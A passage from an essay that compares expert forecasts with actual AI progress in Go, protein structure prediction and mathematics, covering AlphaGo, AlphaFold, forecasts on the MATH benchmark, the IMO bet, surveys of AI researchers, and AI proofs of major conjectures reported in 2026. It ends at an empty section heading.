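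The team trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between strong players, until it predicted 57 percent of them. A network that only imitates people is unlikely to surpass the best of them, so the team then used reinforcement learning, making versions of the network play each other thousands of times and strengthening the moves that led to wins. These games were also used to train the value network to predict the winner from a position, since the outcome of each was known. Silver and Hassabis wrote that people had believed such an evaluation was impossible.

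AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks using Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the policy network guided the search towards sensible moves and the value network helped to evaluate the positions it reached. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs. It also beat them when they had four free moves.

### The matches

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, behind closed doors in London and won 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move.

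DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016 and said that AlphaGo would next play Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, so the result was weak evidence of how AlphaGo would do against Lee. One researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought the method was a bigger advance than Deep Blue and that superhuman play was "quite likely" within reach, but noted that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, had not beaten the best player in the world. Lee said he was confident he could win.

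AlphaGo won the match in Seoul that March by four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) records. Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, but its estimate of its chances did not drop until move 87, according to Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*. The value network had misjudged the position for several moves, the kind of error that programmers had long feared in Go.

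### How far ahead of the trend

Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a program's win over an elite Go professional to take at least another ten years. They cited no survey, and Bowling and Yamashita had expected it sooner. A program that arrives well before experts expected may also be roughly in line with past progress, if the experts misread the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by two units a year and suddenly gains 200, that is a jump of about 100 years. The investigation found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of 38 technological trends, although AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain one. Go isn't among the completed cases. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, which names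 AlphaGo's jump in playing strength, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important one to check.

Ranks from computer-go.info allow a rough estimate of when Go programs would have reached top professional level at their earlier rate of progress. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. The site treats each amateur rank as worth one handicap stone and places top professionals at about 9 dan. On this scale, Handtalk played at around 6 kyu at the end of 1997 and Crazy Stone at about 5½ dan in March 2013, a gain of 10½ ranks in a little over 15 years, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the remaining 3½ ranks would have taken until the spring of 2018, about two years after AlphaGo beat Lee. Crazy Stone gained nothing over the next year, so measuring up to March 2014 moves the expected date to the summer of 2019, more than three years after AlphaGo's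 win.

These figures count only the time to reach Lee's level. AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, so its full lead over the trend was larger. The straight line also smooths over the stall before 2006 and the rapid gains after it, which is why Yamashita, who drew his line in 2011, got an earlier date. Still, a lead of a few years is much shorter than the ten years in DeepMind's announcement. According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs needed more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman, a level Grace dates to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

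Some of AlphaGo's lead over other programs came from computing power. It used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan, whereas programs at one event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to more than 3,000, and a player with an 800-point advantage should score about 99 percent. But hardware can't explain the whole lead, since the single-machine version had already beaten the other programs almost every time. Properly separating the effects of hardware and software would require testing Crazy Stone or its main rival, Zen, on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's.

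DeepMind also put in far more effort. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two people wrote most Go programs. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether progress in Go would have jumped at all if there had been money in it earlier. Small teams were already using neural networks to catch up. In the months before DeepMind's announcement, one or two researchers at Facebook had used them to improve their program by two or three ranks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a public Go server in January 2016.

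## Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2020

In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind began working on predicting the structures of proteins, a problem biologists had been attempting for almost fifty years. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from DNA, but finding the structure by experiment may take years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), databases held 180 million sequences by then but only about 170,000 structures.

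The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's sequence should fully determine its shape, so a computer ought to be able to work out the shape from the sequence. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take up 10^300 shapes, too many for a computer to check in the lifetime of the universe. Real proteins fold in as little as a few milliseconds, so there had to be a way to find the right shape without trying them all.

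### The contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them had "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started a blind contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just found or are about to find, and release only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit models. Assessors then compare the models with the experimental results without knowing which team made which model.

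The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 45, 65, 80 and 90 percent of its amino acids within the four limits scores 280 ÷ 4 = 70.

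Very roughly, a score of 20 is no better than a random guess, 50 means that the overall fold is right, and 70 means that most of the local arrangement is also right. Moult regarded about 90 as competitive with experiment, though Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), put the threshold at 95. A model with every amino acid within 2 ångströms of its true position still scores only 75 if none are within 1 ångström, and a score of 90 requires at least 60 percent to be within 1 ångström.

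### The slow years

After the first CASP contest, in 1994, the organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions". The only reliable method was to find a related protein with a known structure and copy that structure. For proteins without such a relative, which CASP calls free-modelling targets, the first predictions were essentially random. After the second contest, in 1996, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0" and quoted an organiser who saw encouraging signs but thought the field was "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". Better searches for distant relatives raised the scores until 2002. Overall progress then nearly stopped until 2016, and some researchers wondered whether the problem would ever be solved.

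Progress came from evolutionary evidence. The attraction between a positively charged amino acid and a negatively charged one next to it can help hold a protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, a second mutation that reverses the other can restore the bond, as Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* explains. Two positions that keep changing together across many species are therefore probably touching, even if they are far apart in the chain.

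Since 1994, researchers had tried to predict which positions in a protein touch by looking for positions that change together. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20 percent of their most confident predictions were right. They examined each pair of positions separately, but if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. Newer statistical methods considered all the pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. Neural networks then improved on those methods by treating the table of possible contacts as an image.

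DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018 and won the free-modelling category. Its program, AlphaFold, predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids instead of just whether they touched, and gave a probability for each possible distance. The team turned these probabilities into an energy-like score and adjusted the protein's structure step by step to minimize it. They had begun with a more complicated way of assembling the structure, but dropped it halfway through the contest when they found that the simpler one worked. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had independently started predicting distances.

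| Contest | Contacts predicted correctly | Best models of the hardest targets (GDT) | Main new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | About 40 | Statistics on all pairs at once |
| 2018 | 70% | Just over 60 | Deep neural networks, distances |
| 2020 | No further gain | About 85 | Attention, end-to-end training |

Anyone who expected the 2018 gain to repeat would have forecast a score of about 80 for 2020. That is fairly close to the actual result, but few specialists would have trusted a trend based on two contests after more than a decade of stagnation.

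### AlQuraishi's forecast

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own program in the 2018 contest, estimated in a blog post that December, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, that the field had made almost two contests' worth of progress at once. If that pace continued, the average score might reach about 85 in four years, and people could then call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. But he saw "no real reason to believe" that it would continue without new ideas. He also suspected that people had left the meeting too optimistic, because DeepMind could join the field only once. In the journal version published the following May, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), he changed his estimate from four years to about five.

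In November 2020 DeepMind's second version, AlphaFold 2, achieved a median score of 92.4. AlQuraishi then described his earlier expectations in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, and they differ somewhat from what he had published:

| Expectation | When he wrote it down | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of about 85, if the trend continued | December 2018 | 2022 | Median of 87.0 on free-modelling targets in 2020 |
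| Median between 70 and 90 | December 2020 | 2022 | Median of 92.4 on all targets in 2020 |
| Above 90 for most targets | December 2020 | Late 2020s | About two thirds of targets in 2020 |
| Good predictions from one sequence, without its relatives | December 2018 | Perhaps 20 years away | A few by 2021 |

His published forecast concerned free-modelling targets, so the fair comparison is with AlphaFold 2's median score of 87.0 on those targets, not the better-known 92.4. The average would probably be a little lower than the median, because a few models were very poor. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly the level he had forecast, in two years instead of four. He had also attached a condition and a warning to the forecast, so it was hardly a dismissal.

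The expectation about scores above 90 was wrong by much more, perhaps seven years or longer, but AlQuraishi says he "never wrote it" in 2018. He first wrote it down after the event, so nobody can check it. He is probably remembering it honestly, because he was correcting people on Twitter who praised him for having predicted the result. He also recalled guessing a median of about 80 even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved.

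### What AlphaFold 2 changed

A program lines up the protein's sequence with those of its relatives, sometimes many thousands of them, to find positions that change together. Earlier programs reduced this alignment to a table of how strongly each pair of positions was linked, and gave the table to a neural network. The table couldn't show patterns involving three or more positions, and sequences that didn't belong in the alignment distorted it.

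AlphaFold 2 works on the raw alignment. It uses attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input, so it can give misleading sequences little weight. The network also keeps an estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related. It repeatedly uses the alignment to improve this estimate and the estimate to reinterpret the alignment.

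The other big change was end-to-end training. In the first AlphaFold, a neural network predicted distances and a separate procedure turned them into a shape, so the network was trained to predict accurate distances rather than accurate shapes. Predicted distances can also contradict each other. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 15 apart, but a network can predict all three. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly. During training, an error in the final shape leads to adjustments in every part of the network, including the part that processes the alignment.

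AlQuraishi had built one of the first end-to-end programs for protein structure prediction. It did poorly in 2018, which he thought was mostly because it didn't use co-evolution. He therefore understood end-to-end prediction better than almost anyone, but was still surprised by how well it worked when combined with co-evolution.

*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' official account, also lists two smaller changes. DeepMind built some facts about protein geometry into the network and had it estimate its own error at each position. Training took 128 processor cores a few weeks, which was a lot for a university group but modest for a large AI company.

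The models were so accurate that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said in August 2020 that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". No one had yet told the assessors who was behind the entry. Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a microbe's receptor protein. For almost ten years they had been unable to turn their X-ray measurements of it into a structure, so there was no known answer to copy. Starting from AlphaFold 2's model, they solved the structure easily.

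### What experts said before and after

The best-known quotations about AlphaFold date from after the result. Moult spoke of "wondering if we'd ever get there". The biologist Janet Thornton, a former CASP assessor, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. In a statement that DeepMind published with its announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, the president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

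These remarks are good evidence that the result surprised people, but they can't show when the same people would have expected it if asked in 2019. Ramakrishnan was also speaking for others he didn't name. AlQuraishi, the one specialist whose dated forecast is easy to find, had estimated that it would take four or five years to reach a lower standard of accuracy.

There seem to be very few dismissals from before AlphaFold 2's result. The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), came closest when they wrote in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, thirteen months before that result, that "we are still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". This was a correct description of how accurate the models were at the time, not a prediction of how long it would take to improve them. In the same article, they said that the problem of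 the overall fold was "essentially solved" for single proteins with enough known relatives, and that they expected deep learning to bring more progress in 2020.

The organisers were more clearly wrong about method. In 2008 they added a category for refining approximate models, because they thought that learning from known structures could improve accuracy only up to a point and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. In 2021 they wrote that this assumption looked incorrect. No refinement of any team's model came close to what AlphaFold 2 had produced directly. Fotland made a similar mistake when he believed that a Go program would have to play like a person. In both cases, experts correctly saw the limits of existing programs but guessed wrongly what would overcome them.

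Premature optimism is at least as easy to find as dismissal. The abstract of *The protein folding problem* (2007) describes folding as "once regarded as a grand challenge" and says that structure prediction "has now become quite good". According to UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Predicting protein shape*, the journal Science discussed the subject in August 2008 under the title "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". Scores had barely changed for about six years by then, and the next big improvement came eight years later.

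Researchers' choices of topic are also evidence of what they expected. The doctoral student who wrote the Oxford Protein Informatics Group account had chosen structure prediction believing it needed several more years of work, and wondered after the contest whether to change topics. Many other researchers had probably chosen the field with the same expectation.

Protein folding is therefore a weak example of a mistaken dismissal. AlphaFold 2 arrived earlier than specialists expected, but nobody seems to have argued in print shortly beforehand that accurate prediction was impossible or decades away, as Newcomb did with flight. The only written forecast that can be scored was wrong by about two years.

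### The dispute over "solved"

The CASP organisers declared in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem for single proteins. The crystallographer Helliwell, in *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020), accepted that it was a breakthrough in predicting folds but pointed out that a protein's function depends on exactly where its atoms are. He asked how precisely the program had placed each atom. He added that about a third of proteins contain metals, and that nobody could yet predict which metal binds where. The same was true of many other small molecules that bind to proteins, which matter a great deal for drug design.

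Another objection was that AlphaFold 2 relied on related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that in 2020 the scores on the hardest targets didn't fall when fewer related sequences were available. DeepMind's larger tests found that accuracy did fall when there were fewer than about 30 sequences, though some predictions were very accurate with only one.

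Critics also objected that the program finds a protein's final shape without showing how the protein gets there. Some biologists had concluded from Levinthal's enormous number of possible shapes that each protein must follow a special path, and that a true solution would have to include it. The organisers called this argument fallacious. A protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the final shape as a slope guides a ball to the bottom of a valley, so a particular route needn't have evolved.

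Lupas and colleagues considered the problem solved in one sense but not in another. They thought AlphaFold 2 could deduce the shape of most proteins that have a stable one from their sequences, and they considered the objections about related proteins and understanding a matter of semantics. But a sequence also determines how a protein folds, how it moves and what it binds to, and AlphaFold 2 did not cover any of these. AlQuraishi also called AlphaFold 2 a solution, and thought that most of the remaining cases were now engineering problems.

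They mostly agreed about what the program could do, but the choice of words still matters for judging forecasts. Someone who said in 2018 that protein folding would still be unsolved in 2020 was wrong if they meant predicting the shapes of single proteins, and right if they meant explaining the process of folding.

### Since 2020

Most proteins work in groups, and the 2020 contest brought little progress on predicting how they fit together. AlQuraishi predicted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that solving this problem would be easier than predicting the structures of single proteins had been. He seems to have been right. DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes in 2021, and scores for complexes rose sharply at the 2022 contest. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and many small molecules, including some of the cases Helliwell had raised. By then DeepMind had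 published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design.

Predicting how proteins move has proved harder. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. The 2025 review *AlphaFold 3* lists this as a limitation and says that experiments still lead the field to some extent. Newer programs, such as Microsoft's BioEmu, try to predict the whole range of shapes a protein takes.

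Understanding of how proteins fold has advanced least. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) credits AlphaFold 2 with solving one part of the folding problem, but a program can predict a protein's final shape without reproducing the steps that lead to it. In 2020, AlQuraishi thought explaining those steps might take five, ten or a hundred years.

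## Language models and mathematics, 2021 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In August 2021 the best such model scored 6.9 percent on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had compiled the test, paid for forecasts of how quickly that score would rise. The forecasters gave their numbers in advance, so the evidence doesn't depend on their memories, as it does for AlQuraishi's unwritten expectations about protein folding.

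### From 7 percent to 50 in a year

Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, and all of their average forecasts turned out too low.

| Date | Forecast of August 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | About 97%, on a selection of 500 problems |

Steinhardt had thought the forecasts were too bold. He wrote in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and that he couldn't see how the forecasters had arrived at such a number for 2025. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

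The 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a model that Google had trained further on mathematical papers and web pages. Minerva wrote out its working before giving an answer, attempted each problem many times, and submitted its most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40 percent of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but over a hundred attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. The method fails if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

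Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted toward the 2022 forecast. If it had waited until July, that forecast would have looked much better, but the one for 2023 would still have been far too low.

The forecasters had some excuses, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used software without that limit. Samotsvety thought there was about a 75 percent chance that the best score would still be below 50.3 percent in 2026.

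The forecasters should probably have given wider ranges. Few people had tried the test, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and scores on new tests sometimes jump. The best score on Lambada, an earlier language test, had gone from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. The forecasts for June 2022 were closer on Steinhardt's other three tests, and one was too high. The forecasters expected image classifiers to identify 70.4 percent of deliberately distorted pictures, and the best one identified 66.6 percent.

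Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his range, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he compared several groups and concluded that AI experts had done fairly well. A year earlier, he had suspected from remarks in hallway conversations that they were worse than the Hypermind forecasters. People seem to be more careful when they have to write down a probability, and most of the famous dismissals, including Rutherford's and Kelvin's, were remarks made without one.

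### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI:

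| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. These errors weren't independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would get every question wrong.

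The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't generally pessimistic about new technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 0.60 million.

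Across the 38 questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

### Gold at the Olympiad

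The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and about one in twelve wins gold. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, argued about when an AI would win gold. Christiano first put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at under 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

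Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of the bet and how to score it. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so he would gain one bit of credit if it happened. If it didn't, the ratio in Christiano's favor would be only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, which is worth about an eighth of a bit. A forecaster who says that something is unlikely gains little each time it fails to happen and loses much more when it does.

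Christiano said he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. One reader put the chance at 30 percent. A play-money market on the bet stood at 58 percent until another reader bet it down to 40.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano accepted that he had lost. As with Fermi's 10 percent, one result can't show that 8 percent was a bad estimate, but it favours higher estimates.

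Christiano was wrong about the medal, but his second forecast, which people rarely mention, was right. He gave only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but problem 3 counted instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted. A DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither OpenAI's system nor Google's solved it.

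A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest told Christiano that gold would be much easier than he thought. A special-purpose program could already solve most geometry problems, which would be worth 14 points in a good year, and a few easy problems of other kinds might supply the rest. DeepMind used a geometry program to win silver in 2024, but the systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The juror, like Hsu with Go, correctly expected success but was partly wrong about the method.

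The models had been trained on thousands of old Olympiad problems. A capability skeptic could object to this, but human contestants have read many of them too. In the discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one reader recalled a medallist who had gone through dozens of books of old problems.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In its surveys, AI Impacts has questioned a much larger number of experts, all researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines that could do the same for every occupation.

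| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers forecast for tasks hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer between two surveys about a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The researchers probably had no detailed model of progress and were reacting to what they had just seen.

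An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates in each row should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Changing the wording therefore moved the dates much more than a year of unusually fast progress did, and neither column is very reliable as a forecast.

The median researcher in the 2016 survey also expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, in about 34 years. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

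The researchers expected AI to take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely come up with and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. By the end of 2026, AI had proved several theorems more important than most of what those journals publish. But people had posed the best-known ones long before, so one could still argue that AI had not met the requirement to come up with the theorems itself.

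### LeCun on what text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the most quoted dismissal of language models. Everybody knows that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that he believed no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

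Within about a year, people were putting this example to chatbots, which answered it correctly. LeCun's argument, like Le Conte's against flying machines, was logically valid but had a false premise. Even if no book says that an object on a pushed table moves with it, many texts mention trays, carts and spilled drinks, and a model can combine what it learns from them.

Retellings often broaden LeCun's claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that LeCun had said even GPT-5000 would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world. LeCun does believe something like that, but his example was much narrower, and a model's correct answer about the table refutes only that example.

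LeCun added a mathematical argument in 2023. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer with n pieces stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes an error in one of every thousand pieces on average, an answer of a thousand pieces has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. For ten thousand pieces, the chance is less than one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. People also make mistakes in long calculations, but they check their work and correct it, and newer models have learned to do the same.

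He has not changed his mind about the larger question of how to reach human-level AI. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would get there "by just scaling up" large language models. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still regarded the approach as essentially a dead end. He wants systems that learn from video and other data to predict the effects of their actions.

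He now makes an exception for two fields, evidently mathematics and programming. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes his explanation that reasoning in these fields consists of manipulating symbols. For everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, he said, language models are "just never going to get there". The exception makes sense, but he made it after the models had succeeded, and in 2022 he had not said that text would be enough for advanced mathematics.

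The word "just" also makes his claim about scaling hard to test. Today's leading models are trained on images as well as text, and on problems with checkable answers, and they can use other software. If one of their successors reaches human level, he could reasonably say that it is more than a scaled-up language model.

### Caplan's exam

ChatGPT received a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Soon afterwards, in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), he argued that at least 95 percent of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan would grade the papers, and another economist would hear appeals.

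Three months later a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, which scored 73 out of 100. An A began at 60, and only three of Caplan's students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck, so he didn't concede.

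GPT-4 answered two of the six true-or-false questions wrongly, and in one of those it failed to apply basic supply and demand. Caplan wondered whether the model had seen his published answers during training, so he tried it on a midterm for a new course that had no earlier exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest score in the class.

Caplan gave no source for his 95 percent, but the bigger problem is its relevance. The rate at which inventions fail to meet their promoters' hopes is weak evidence about whether a program that already earns a D on an economics exam will earn an A within six years, because a technology can disappoint its investors and still pass the exam. To judge that, he needed to know how quickly earlier programs had improved on tests they were starting to pass. Scores on MATH had risen from 6.9 to 50.3 percent the year before.

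### The proofs of 2026

In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest questions on FrontierMath, a new test written by mathematicians, and said AI would probably be unable to solve them for at least several years. Models at the time scored about 2 percent on the whole test. OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent the next month, but Tao's forecast was about the hardest questions, and a year later the best models still failed more than half of the test.

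In mid-January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that the forecast seemed to have failed by summer, when AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, though on a closer look this was less clear. The newsletter had also forecast how long the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate would take a skilled person. By early March, that estimate already looked too low.

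The larger results came that autumn, a year after an announcement about AI and the problems of Paul Erdős had turned out to be wrong. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

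The model made progress on roughly 9 percent of the 4,000 or so problems it tried. Someone who predicted that it would fail on a particular problem would usually have been right. The successes were still remarkable, because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved and the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

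On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. This matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives an estimate of 50,849,235 primes below a billion, and the true number is 50,847,534, about 1,700 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a billion can't exceed about 26,000, and a similar limit holds for every larger number.

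According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the code people had ever written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By LeCun's formula, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects faulty steps, and the model can retry each one until it works.

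Mathematicians usually need months to check an important proof, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A group of them checked the Riemann hypothesis proof in a day using several checking programs. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement that they had "full confidence" in it. So experts never had a period when they could reasonably doubt the result, as Kelvin had doubted X-rays.

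Most of the evidence that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a surprise dates from afterwards. Yates, a mathematician, compares it to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) calls it one of the biggest shocks from AI-assisted mathematics so far. An earlier expectation is known only second-hand, from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If he is right, their forecast was about nine years too late.

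Yudkowsky also explained why this proof was better evidence than the earlier ones. When AI solves a few problems out of thousands, they may be the ones that turned out to be easy for it. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test for decades, so nobody could have chosen it after seeing the result. Alpöge contributed to the proof too, guiding the approach until, by his own account, Claude overtook him near the end.

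Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s about the cost of calculation. For a square of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, two similar formulas are:

- Determinant: ad − bc
- Permanent: ad + bc

For larger squares, the two formulas are longer but still have the same terms and differ only in their signs. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts. For a square with 30 rows, a computer needs tens of thousands of steps to find the determinant, but the best general methods known for the permanent take tens of billions. The new proofs show that, as the squares grow, no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in anything close to the number of steps needed for the determinant.

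### Where AI fell short of forecasts

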